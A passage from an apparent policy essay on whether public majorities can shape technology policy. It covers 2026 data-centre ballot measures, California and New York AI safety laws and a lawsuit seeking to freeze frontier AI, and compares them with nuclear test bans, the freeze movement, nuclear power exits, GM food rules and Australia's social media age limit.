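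But states with initiatives differ from the others in many ways. Most are in the West, and something else about their politics could explain the result. In *Gun Behind the Door?* (1996), Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin found no sign that initiatives made state policy more responsive to opinion. Matsusaka objected that they had measured responsiveness, not congruence. This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to Lax and Phillips, who did measure congruence. The largest influences they found were an issue's salience, how professional the legislature was, and term limits. Initiatives probably help majorities, but perhaps by less than Matsusaka estimated.

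Another objection is that voters cannot judge a technical measure. Arthur Lupia tested this in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) by surveying Californians who had just voted on five rival insurance measures. Those who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry wanted, voted much as well-informed people did. The industry's position would be a less reliable guide for AI, because Anthropic has funded one side and OpenAI's president the other.

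Companies can use initiatives too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on a California initiative that let them avoid treating their drivers as employees, and 59% of voters approved it.

### The data centre votes

In 2026 Americans voted directly on data centres far more than on AI itself. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40 of them (Montminy, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). Including earlier votes that year, voters had chosen to limit development in 46 of 47 measures by mid-November (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in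 2026*).

Montminy sorted 50 measures from 2026, including three scheduled for December, into four types:

| Type | Number | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans and moratoriums | 24 | Binding | Conneaut, Ohio, banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts |
| Questions to residents | 10 | Advisory | Four Illinois townships asked whether to permit data centres |
| Decisions on one project | 9 | Binding | Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled a vote on bonds for a data centre |
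| Approval and zoning rules | 7 | Binding | Janesville, Wisconsin, required a public vote on projects costing over $450 million |

People's tendency to say yes cannot explain these results. In November, voters said yes to 27 of the 28 measures in which a yes vote limited data centres, and no to all 13 in which a yes vote allowed or supported them. An organiser told Ruddock (2026), for *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote.

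But these towns were not representative of the country. Of the 38 measures planned as of September, 31 came from residents' petitions (Byrne 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*), and people tend to petition where they are already angry. An NBC exit poll, which is better evidence of national opinion, found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

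Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, went furthest. They banned data centres and recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

Their reasons had little to do with AI risk, though. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, listed electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. Trapnell mentioned water, land and noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, mentioned pollution. If one town bans a data centre, the developer may build it in another, and a model trained there is just as dangerous.

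The NBC poll also found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, far more than the 1% in Cygnal's survey for whom AI was the main factor. Voters can name several major factors but only one main one, and NBC's figure combines concerns about AI with concerns about data centres, so it is weak evidence that AI risk influenced votes.

Statewide limits on data centres could slow AI development. Stanciuc reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. One site under construction there, meant mostly to serve Anthropic, is planned at 6,400 megawatts. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warned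 that the effect on AI capacity could be substantial.

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but a shortage of data centres is a crude way to do it. It would hold back medical research along with frontier models, and it would not require anyone to test AI systems. Companies could also build abroad. No state has yet held a popular vote on restricting data centres. Campaigners for an Ohio amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts missed the July deadline for the 413,487 signatures they needed, and are now aiming for 2027. In Maine the legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState.

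A state can also easily override local bans, because cities get most of their powers from the state. In November 2014 voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, by 59% to 41%. The next May the state passed a law that stopped cities from banning fracking, and Denton repealed its ban. Ohio's local bans look safer for now, since the state's next governor campaigned against the rapid building of data centres.

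### How an initiative can work without a vote

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a campaign that gathered enough signatures to put a privacy initiative on California's ballot. On 28 June, the last day he could withdraw it, legislators passed a privacy bill with no votes against, the governor signed it, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative. Technology companies disliked the bill but feared the initiative more, because it would have given consumers broader rights to sue and been much harder for legislators to amend than an ordinary law.

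The threat of an initiative works by changing what happens if legislators do nothing. On the earlier 0-to-100 scale, if existing law is at 20, a legislator who prefers 35 rejects anything stricter than 50. If an initiative at 70 looks certain to pass, doing nothing leads to 70, so the same legislator will accept any law up to 70. A bill at 55 can then pass even though nobody has changed their mind about the policy.

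Supporters of AI testing could try this in any of the 23 states that MultiState counts as allowing citizen-initiated measures. The threat's credibility depends on money for collecting signatures and on polls showing that the measure would win, and polling is the AI supermajority's greatest strength.

### What California and New York require

State legislatures passed the two main state laws on AI risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and violations can cost up to $1 million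 each.

That December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar rules and is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million.

Neither law requires models to pass an independent test before release, although most voters want something close to that. California's threshold could also miss a dangerous model that a company had trained more efficiently. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of a clause that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A governor cannot veto an initiative, so California voters could in principle enact the stronger law that their legislature could not. New York has no statewide initiatives.

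In California, SB 53 stops cities from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Voters in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot act against AI models as Piqua did against data centres.

A state initiative could affect companies well beyond the state's borders. In 2018, 63% of California voters approved a ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the pigs were raised. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and producers sued, but the US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023. An initiative that barred companies from offering untested frontier models in California would work the same way. Few developers would want to give up the state's customers, and a model tested for California would already be tested when it was released elsewhere. The next regular chance for such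 a vote is November 2028.

A state initiative is probably the best way for a majority worried about AI risk to get around Congress, but a federal law can override it as easily as any other state law, however many people voted for it. Smith expects the patchwork of state AI laws to outlast the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible. If that standard were weak and pre-empted state law, Californians could lose the rule they had voted for.

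### Asking a judge instead

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They are using California's unfair competition law, which lets a court order a business to stop an unlawful practice. Among other practices, they object to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*).

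Public support does not help the plaintiffs meet the legal test. They have to show that the companies are breaking an existing law, and they argue that AI development endangers public health and interferes with other people's computers. They also have to show that they lost money or property, a condition that California voters added by initiative in 2004. They say the companies' models have forced them to divert resources from other work.

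Unlike the data centre votes, the suit addresses AI risk directly, but it seeks a halt, while most voters prefer safety standards. A narrower order requiring particular precautions would be closer to majority opinion and easier for a judge to justify. Congress could also end the case by pre-empting such claims. It did something similar in 2005, when it barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, including suits already in court.

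## Did public opposition change nuclear weapons policy?

Public opposition helped bring about the 1963 treaty that ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the open air, and it probably pushed Ronald Reagan towards arms talks in the 1980s. It did not stop the arms race either time, and in 1983 it failed to keep new American missiles out of West Germany. These campaigns resemble the one over AI risk because people feared a catastrophe, few of them understood the technical details, and governments worried about falling behind a rival.

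### The test ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). One American test in the Pacific in 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust from the explosion, known as fallout, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

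The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, although its own studies gave reason to question the safety of strontium-90 in food. The body treats this radioactive substance much like calcium, so children who drank contaminated milk stored it in their bones and teeth. Scientists in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth in 1958, and by 1961 they had reported that strontium-90 levels had risen. That November, thousands of women in about 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest.

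The polls don't fit very well with the idea that fear of fallout produced the treaty. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed 42 national and 18 state surveys and found that Americans held two steady opinions at once. On average, 60% supported continued American testing and 67% supported an agreement with the Soviet Union to stop. In surveys from 1955 and 1956, 80% said the United States should not stop its hydrogen bomb tests, but 62% of those people thought an agreement binding every country to stop was a good idea. Counting the 15% who wanted the United States to stop anyway, about 65% of the public supported stopping under such an agreement.

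Only 10% to 20% of Americans gave fallout as their reason for wanting to end nuclear tests. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported a July 1963 survey in which 73% favoured a test ban and 17% opposed it. About a third of the supporters had conditions, such as inspections, and 10% of the public mentioned reducing fallout.

A politician could lose support by failing to distinguish between stopping nuclear tests alone and stopping them jointly with the Soviets. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed an end to large hydrogen bomb tests without making clear that the Soviets would have to stop too. President Eisenhower attacked the proposal as one-sided and won easily. Over the next two years, Eisenhower moved towards a joint ban and mentioned public opinion as one of the pressures on him. Talks opened in 1958,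 and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. The Soviets resumed testing in 1961, so President Kennedy did too, and 82% of Americans approved of his decision in a Harris poll.

### Why Kennedy settled for a partial ban

The talks were meant to ban every test, but they stalled over inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Americans lowered their demand from 20 visits a year to 8 or 10, and Kennedy would have considered 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 2 or 3 at most.

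The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on 5 August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, because a ban on those tests needed no inspectors. These tests spread the most fallout, and protesters wanted them stopped. But the treaty still allowed underground tests, and the dispute over inspections explains that limit better than the protests do.

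Kennedy also had his own reasons for wanting the treaty. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and particularly wanted to hold back China's nuclear program. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reduce the danger of war. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, public opinion alone probably would not have produced the treaty, and the crisis and Khrushchev's political difficulties at home also mattered.

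Opinion mattered more for ratification, which needed two thirds of the Senate. Kennedy first had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, because their opposition would have defeated the treaty. They supported it on condition that the United States kept testing underground, improved its monitoring and stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The White House lobbied doubtful Republicans, and their Senate leader, Everett Dirksen, backed the treaty. A majority of Senate Republicans voted for it, according to the Council for a Livable World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009). The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

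Graham argues that favourable polls deterred senators from fighting the treaty. Twenty-three senators had regularly opposed Kennedy on related issues, so opponents needed only about a dozen more votes to defeat it. The timing weakens this argument a little, because NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* reported at the end of July that officials already expected at least 80 votes, before most of the polls on the finished treaty had come out. But Harris had found broad support for a ban three weeks earlier, and senators very likely knew about it.

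Allowing underground tests probably won the treaty more Senate votes than any poll did. A private count that May had given a complete ban about 57 votes, ten short of ratification. The partial ban won 23 more than that, but it let testing continue out of sight. The United States held about 700 more tests, all of them underground, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made such tests routine.

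A treaty banning all nuclear tests did not reach a Senate vote until October 1999. A poll arranged by its supporters found Americans in favour by 82% to 14%, according to the Congressional Record. President Clinton also supported it, but only 48 senators voted for it. In a survey that began two days later, Pew Research Center (1999) found that just 49% of Americans were aware of the vote. Forty-seven percent opposed the Senate's decision and 26% supported it, so many people who liked the treaty in principle had no opinion about its defeat.

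### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, drafted a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking only the United States to stop. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt if it applied to both countries. Five polls in 1983 found that an average of 72% supported a halt by both countries and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in six polls the year before.

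Supporters also voted and marched for the freeze. In November 1980 it won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, the largest political rally the country had seen. That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, and it won in nine of the ten states and all but three of the cities and counties that held votes. These votes were advisory, because no state can negotiate with another country.

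Reagan, who had come to office promising a nuclear build-up, fought the campaign hard. His deputy national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, led a group of officials who travelled the country speaking against it. Reagan said "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour of a nuclear freeze by 278 to 149. Members could therefore please supporters of the freeze without stopping any weapons. Three weeks later the House approved money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have blocked. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, but Reagan, who opposed it, carried 49 of the 50 states, so most people who favoured a freeze evidently did not base their vote on it.

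### Did the movement change Reagan's mind?

Reagan changed course, although the two superpowers never agreed on a freeze. In April 1982, a month after senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which abolished both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

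Wittner, who is openly sympathetic to the movement, gives it much of the credit. McFarlane told him that the White House had seen the freeze as a possible threat to Reagan's re-election. In the autumn of 1983, with protests spreading, Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might propose to the Soviets that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. That remark is unusually direct evidence that he was thinking about politics. Some of Reagan's allies also noticed a change. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner quotes the conservative campaigner Terry Dolan complaining that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

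*Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) combines a statistical analysis of the Cold War with case studies and finds that protest contributed significantly to American decisions to seek strategic arms control. But seeking an agreement is much easier than getting one, since a president can open talks and then make demands that the other side will refuse.

Other historians think Reagan needed little outside pressure. Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons for decades and built up American forces partly to make the Soviets bargain. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer dates his turn toward conciliation to January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. She attributes it largely to Reagan's own fear of nuclear war, which had grown after Soviet leaders apparently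 mistook a NATO exercise for preparations to attack.

The most common explanation is that Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and made concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Wittner replies that Gorbachev had learned from Western activists, and Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* makes a similar case about networks of scientists and doctors. Gorbachev did credit antiwar organisations with influencing his thinking. But he had good reason to flatter them, and a weak economy would have given him a motive to disarm even without their influence.

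The order of events suggests that the movement influenced what Reagan said and his willingness to negotiate more than it influenced the treaties. The movement was strongest in 1982 and 1983, when the United States and the Soviet Union reached no arms agreements. They signed the INF Treaty in 1987, after the movement had faded and the Soviet leadership had changed. Reagan's personal views cannot fully explain his turn toward arms control either, because he had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated, and his language softened just as the freeze became popular.

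### The missiles in West Germany

NATO decided in December 1979 to put 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe by the end of 1983 unless talks with the Soviets made them unnecessary. It was responding to the SS-20, a Soviet missile that could hit Western Europe but not the United States. West Germany was to receive all 108 of the fastest type, the Pershing II.

Most West Germans did not want the missiles if there was any alternative. Rattinger's *The Federal Republic of Germany* reports a July 1983 survey that asked what should happen if the talks had produced no agreement by the autumn. Seventy-six percent wanted to keep negotiating without deploying the missiles. That figure fell to 65% in September, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner. Combined support for the two other options, deploying while negotiating and deploying without further talks, rose from 23% in July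 to 34% in September.

The government could cite the results of other poll questions. In August, 49% called NATO's decision a good one and 23% disagreed. When a question mentioned that SS-20s would still be aimed at Western Europe, 37% favoured the Pershing II and 40% opposed it. Asked to choose between accepting missiles and leaving NATO, 46% chose missiles and 22% chose leaving. Early in the debate, in May 1981, only 9% could correctly describe what NATO had decided, and 62% agreed that such matters were too complex for ordinary citizens to judge.

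These results are compatible. People liked the plan to negotiate and arm at the same time, but disliked the arming itself. Opposition was highest, at 79%, to new missiles in the respondent's own area. Americans likewise object most to data centres near their homes.

More than a million people protested across West Germany in the autumn of 1983, according to *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement* (Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues). One human chain stretched about 108 kilometres. On 22 November the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved the deployment anyway, and the first missiles arrived within days.

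Chancellor Helmut Kohl could point to his election victory on 6 March. His Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies had promised to stand by NATO's decision and won 48.8% of the vote, while their coalition partner, the Free Democrats, won about 7%, according to Chronik der Mauer. The Social Democrats and the Greens, who would vote against the missiles in November, won 43.8% between them. Yet in a February survey, 55% had agreed that West Germany should take no new missiles whatever the Soviet side did. At least a tenth of voters must therefore have opposed the missiles but voted for parties other than the Social Democrats and the Greens. The most likely reason is economic worries, as unemployment was at its highest since the early 1950s.

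Protesters won over a major party. The Social Democrat Helmut Schmidt was chancellor when NATO made its decision on the missiles, but four years later his party rejected it. By then the party was in opposition, so the government lost no votes in parliament. Many opponents of the missiles wanted a referendum, but West Germany had no national procedure for one.

### Kohl's retreat four years later

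In August 1987 Kohl gave way on a smaller question, agreeing to scrap West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles if the INF treaty went ahead. These were older missiles whose nuclear warheads the United States controlled. The Soviets wanted them included in the deal, which Kohl had refused that spring.

Gassert argues in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that Kohl was yielding mainly to opinion at home. About 60% of West Germans wanted to abolish medium-range missiles. Kohl's party had just lost ground in two state elections in which disarmament was a major issue. The Free Democrats had also moved towards the opposition's position, so Kohl now had reason to fear defeat in parliament, which he had not had in 1983. The missiles were also nearly obsolete, so he lost little by giving them up.

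Historians disagree about why opinion shifted. Jeffrey Herf credits Gorbachev, while Wittner sees a delayed victory for the peace movement. Gorbachev explains the timing better. In September 1983, 53% of West Germans felt threatened by the East, and four years later 63% saw no such threat, even though the movement's marches had shrunk. But the memory of the 1983 protests still influenced the government. Gassert thinks the prospect of another autumn of protests made Kohl hesitate, and Becker-Schaum and colleagues report that his government judged that a new public debate about modernising short-range missiles would be unworkable.

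The 1987 treaty also removed the missiles that the protesters had failed to stop. Supporters of deployment claim the treaty as their own success, because they had argued that the Soviets would give up the SS-20 only if NATO had something to trade for it. There is no way to test whether the Soviets would have given it up without the deployment.

### Why similar majorities got different results

| Demand | Public support | President or chancellor | Result |
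|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | 73% | In favour | Treaty allowing underground tests |
| Nuclear freeze, 1983 | 72% | Opposed | Non-binding House resolution |
| Talks without new missiles, West Germany, 1983 | 65% to 76% | Opposed | Missiles deployed |
| Complete test ban, 1999 | 82% | In favour | Senate rejected the treaty |

The size of the majority predicts these outcomes poorly. Graham, whose cases ended in 1980, concluded that support of 70% to 79% makes the political system act and deters opponents, and that support above 80% overwhelms them. The freeze contradicts the first claim, and the 1999 vote contradicts the second. By Graham's rule, the United States should also already have a law on independent safety standards for AI, which 86% of Americans favour.

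Whether the leader wanted the policy mattered more. Kennedy used public support to pass a treaty he was already seeking, while Reagan and Kohl had other plans and could survive ignoring the polls. Kohl changed course only when ignoring them began to threaten his coalition. Clinton's defeat in the Senate shows that a willing president is not enough if more than a third of senators object and half the country does not know a vote has taken place.

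Arms control agreements also required the consent of the Soviet Union, which American and West German voters could not force to accept inspectors or scrap its missiles. This limits the comparison with AI, because Congress could require American developers to test their models without any foreign government's consent. A halt or slowdown in AI development is a closer parallel. The test ban polls suggest that voters may give very different answers about such a measure depending on whether the other side would have to stop too.

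The 1963 treaty passed partly because Kennedy let the armed forces keep the kind of testing they most wanted. A president short of Senate votes for an AI law could make a similar bargain, such as exempting military systems or models that companies use only internally. Most voters would probably still see the law as an AI safety law.

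## What happened when majorities turned against other technologies?

Governments can act on nuclear power, genetically modified crops and social media without a rival's consent, so these cases resemble a law on testing AI models more closely than arms control does. The results varied widely. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France, where a similar majority wanted to give up nuclear power, closed two. Europeans kept genetically modified crops out of most fields and shops, but Americans who wanted labels on modified food got a weak law. Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts, but most of them still use the platforms.

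### Germany's nuclear exit

Germans already favoured giving up nuclear power in the years before Fukushima. In 2000 a government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to close the country's reactors in stages. The Federal Environment Ministry's *FORSA survey* later found that 66% of Germans wanted to keep to that timetable or speed it up. The ministry, led by a Social Democrat, wanted the exit, and the majority was less solid than its survey suggested. In another Forsa poll, taken when people were worried about fuel prices, the public split 46% to 46% on letting some reactors run longer, according to Electricity Forum's *Germans warm to nuclear energy*.

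Angela Merkel, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in 2005, thought it "absurd" to close safe nuclear plants that emitted no carbon dioxide, the German broadcaster DW reported. In October 2010 her coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, despite large protests. Leading businesspeople had bought newspaper advertisements supporting an extension. In February 2011, 76% of Germans opposed nuclear power and only 5% were strongly in favour, according to the University of Texas (2014). But the next federal election was more than two years away, so the government could ignore this opposition fairly safely.

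The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. Merkel suspended the extension three days later, and the government then took the seven oldest reactors offline. On 27 March the state of Baden-Württemberg held an election. Merkel's Christian Democrats had governed there since 1953, and their state premier, Stefan Mappus, was one of the strongest defenders of nuclear power. The party's share of the vote fell from 44% to 39%. The Greens doubled theirs to 24% and took over the state government with the Social Democrats.

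The Christian Democrats won more votes than at the previous state election. They lost power because turnout rose from 53% to 66% and the Greens gained far more. Some Green voters had other grievances, including a new railway station in Stuttgart, but the result shows that a majority can threaten a government without growing if more of its members vote.

Merkel's ministers had the election in mind. According to minutes published by the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, told business leaders that the coming state elections explained the nuclear suspension. He said the minutes were wrong. Winning Baden-Württemberg cannot have been the only motive, though, because Merkel went ahead with the nuclear exit after her party lost there.

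On 30 June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022. Most of the opponents belonged to the Left party, which wanted a faster exit. Merkel could move this fast partly because the earlier government had already worked out a timetable with a similar end date. Supporters of AI testing could likewise have a complete bill ready before an accident makes legislators want one.

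The power companies went to court. In 2016 the Constitutional Court largely upheld the exit but ruled that they deserved some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

Public support for Germany's nuclear phase-out lasted about a decade. In 2016, 70% of Germans still thought it was right, though a company selling green power paid for the poll (Clean Energy Wire, *Majority of Germans still in favour of nuclear phase-out*, 2016). Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas scarce and expensive. That April, 53% wanted the remaining plants to stay open for the time being (DW, *Ukraine war sparks major shift in Germany's energy opinions*, 2022). By August, only 15% wanted to close them on schedule (SNEPC, *Wide public support for keeping German reactors online, say polls*, 2022).

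The government, which now included the Greens, let the last three reactors run for an extra three and a half months and closed them on 15 April 2023. In a poll that month, 59% of Germans opposed the closure. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that a majority wanted to return to nuclear power, but the parties negotiating a new coalition could not agree even to study whether a return was feasible. The status quo bias that had helped keep the reactors open now made the decision to close them harder to reverse. German governments defied a majority in 2010, followed one in 2011 and defied another in 2023.

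The exit also caused harms that voters could not easily see. The think tank Agora Energiewende (2021) found that the exit had not raised the power sector's carbon emissions, but that coal use would have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running and renewables had still expanded, though it doubted that renewables would have grown as quickly. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) put the cost of the exit at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this came from deaths caused by air pollution, and German households were not billed for it.

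### Why France kept its reactors

In June 2011, an Ifop poll for *Le Journal du Dimanche* found that 77% of French people wanted to give up nuclear power. Only 15% wanted to do it quickly. The other 62% preferred to take 25 to 30 years, so a president could agree with them and still leave almost all the work to successors.

France also had much more to lose from giving up nuclear power, which produced about three quarters of its electricity, compared with less than a quarter of Germany's. The state owned most of the company that ran the reactors, and both main parties had supported the industry for decades. The French Greens had no prospect of taking over a major region as the German Greens had done, and French citizens could not force a referendum like the one held in Italy that same month.

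The majority did get a campaign promise from François Hollande, the Socialist who won the French presidency in 2012, to reduce nuclear power to half of the country's electricity by 2025 and close its oldest plant, Fessenheim. Parliament wrote the target into law in 2015. Hollande's successor, Emmanuel Macron, postponed it by ten years and then announced six new reactors, and parliament dropped the target in 2023. Of France's 58 reactors, only the two at Fessenheim closed, in 2020.

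Governments can easily accept distant targets because the leaders who set them have usually left office before the deadline. A law giving AI developers ten years to meet a safety standard would have the same weakness.

### How Europe kept out modified crops

Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s without any accident involving it. In March 1996, after years of insisting that British beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably died from a disease linked to infected cattle. Many consumers were therefore unwilling to accept official assurances about another food when the first shipments of GM soybeans arrived from the United States later that year. *Biotechnology and the European Public* (Gaskell et al., 2000) found that support for GM food had fallen in most EU countries between 1996 and 1999. In a 2001 EU survey, 71% of respondents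 said they did not want GM food and 95% wanted the right to choose.

Supermarkets responded before most governments did. Two British chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, had sold a labelled GM tomato purée since 1996, and it was popular because it was cheaper. But in 1998 a smaller chain, Iceland, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and the large British chains, including Sainsbury's, followed within about a year. The sociologist Rachel Schurman argued in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004) that competition between supermarkets made the biotechnology industry vulnerable. A chain could lose customers by keeping GM soy and had little reason to keep it, because GM soy mainly benefited farmers and seed companies.

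Shoppers who objected to GM food could punish a supermarket much more easily than voters can punish a party, because they could switch shops the same week over that one issue. AI companies' customers can leave too, but a boycott would protect them less than avoiding GM food protects a shopper, because they would be just as exposed if a frontier model escaped control.

EU law also helped the majority, because nobody could grow or sell a GM crop without approval. The EU stopped approving new ones after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. They held 30 of the national governments' 87 votes, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority. The European Commission did not try to force approvals through.

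GM crops needed EU approval before they could be grown or sold, so their opponents won whenever the EU failed to decide. If Congress required government approval before the release of a frontier AI model, political deadlock would hold up releases, whereas now it protects developers from new regulation.

The biotechnology industry could not reverse public opinion. Monsanto, the leading seller of GM seeds, advertised heavily in British newspapers in 1998, but a memo from its pollster, obtained by Greenpeace, reported that public support was collapsing. The industry had more success through foreign governments. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's halt on GM approvals. The EU adopted stricter labelling rules and resumed approvals in May 2004. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay and that bans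 by six national governments lacked a proper scientific basis. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe, and consumers could still refuse to buy it.

In 2015 the EU let governments ban the growing of GM crops on grounds other than safety, such as farming policy. Seventeen countries and four regions used the new rule that year. Farmers in the EU now grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. The majority got its way on food it could identify as GM, but mostly lost on animal feed. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of GM soy a year to feed animals, and shops can sell meat, milk and eggs from those animals without a GM label.

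### How Americans got a weaker label

About nine in ten Americans told pollsters in the early 2010s that companies should label GM food, but few had thought much about it. In a 2013 Rutgers University survey by William Hallman and colleagues, only 7% mentioned GM ingredients when asked what information they wanted added to food labels. In a 2015 survey by Oklahoma State University, 80% supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, which is in almost all food.

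In September 2012, a California initiative to label genetically modified food led by 61% to 25% in a *Los Angeles Times* poll. Food and seed companies then ran advertisements saying that it would raise grocery bills and was full of arbitrary exemptions. Opponents spent about $46 million in all, roughly five times as much as supporters, and the initiative lost with 48.6% of the vote. Similar measures narrowly failed in Washington in 2013 and in Oregon in 2014, where the final margin was 837 votes. An AI safety initiative could lose support in the same way, although Anthropic's money might make the spending less one-sided.

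Vermont's legislature succeeded where these campaigns failed. Its labelling law, which the governor signed in 2014, took effect on 1 July 2016. Vermont had only about 625,000 people, but several food companies, including Campbell Soup and General Mills, decided to label their products nationwide because they did not want to print separate packages for the state.

The industry asked Congress to override Vermont's law with voluntary labelling. The House passed a bill to do this in 2015, but in March 2016 a similar bill got only 48 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate. With Vermont's law about to take effect, senators from both parties negotiated a compromise. In July the Senate passed it by 63 to 30 and the House by 306 to 117. President Obama signed it on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's labels became compulsory.

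The national law required disclosure but let companies provide it through a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. It set no fines for violations. Officials later exempted many highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. Companies did not have to comply until 2022.

The majority who wanted labelling would probably not have got any national law without Vermont's, because the companies accepted one mainly to avoid something stricter. California and New York could play a similar part on AI, especially if they strengthened their laws. But the national law also overrode Vermont's, so Vermonters lost the labels they had chosen. Supporters of AI rules in Congress would need to insist on enforceable standards before agreeing to override state laws, since they would have much less to bargain with afterwards.

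### Australia's age limit for social media

Australia's age limit for social media became law much faster than any of these measures, and no single disaster led to it. Parents and newspapers had campaigned for a limit, and in June 2024 the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised one. The Labor prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 10 September that he would legislate one. YouGov (2024) found that support rose from 61% in August to 77% in mid-November.

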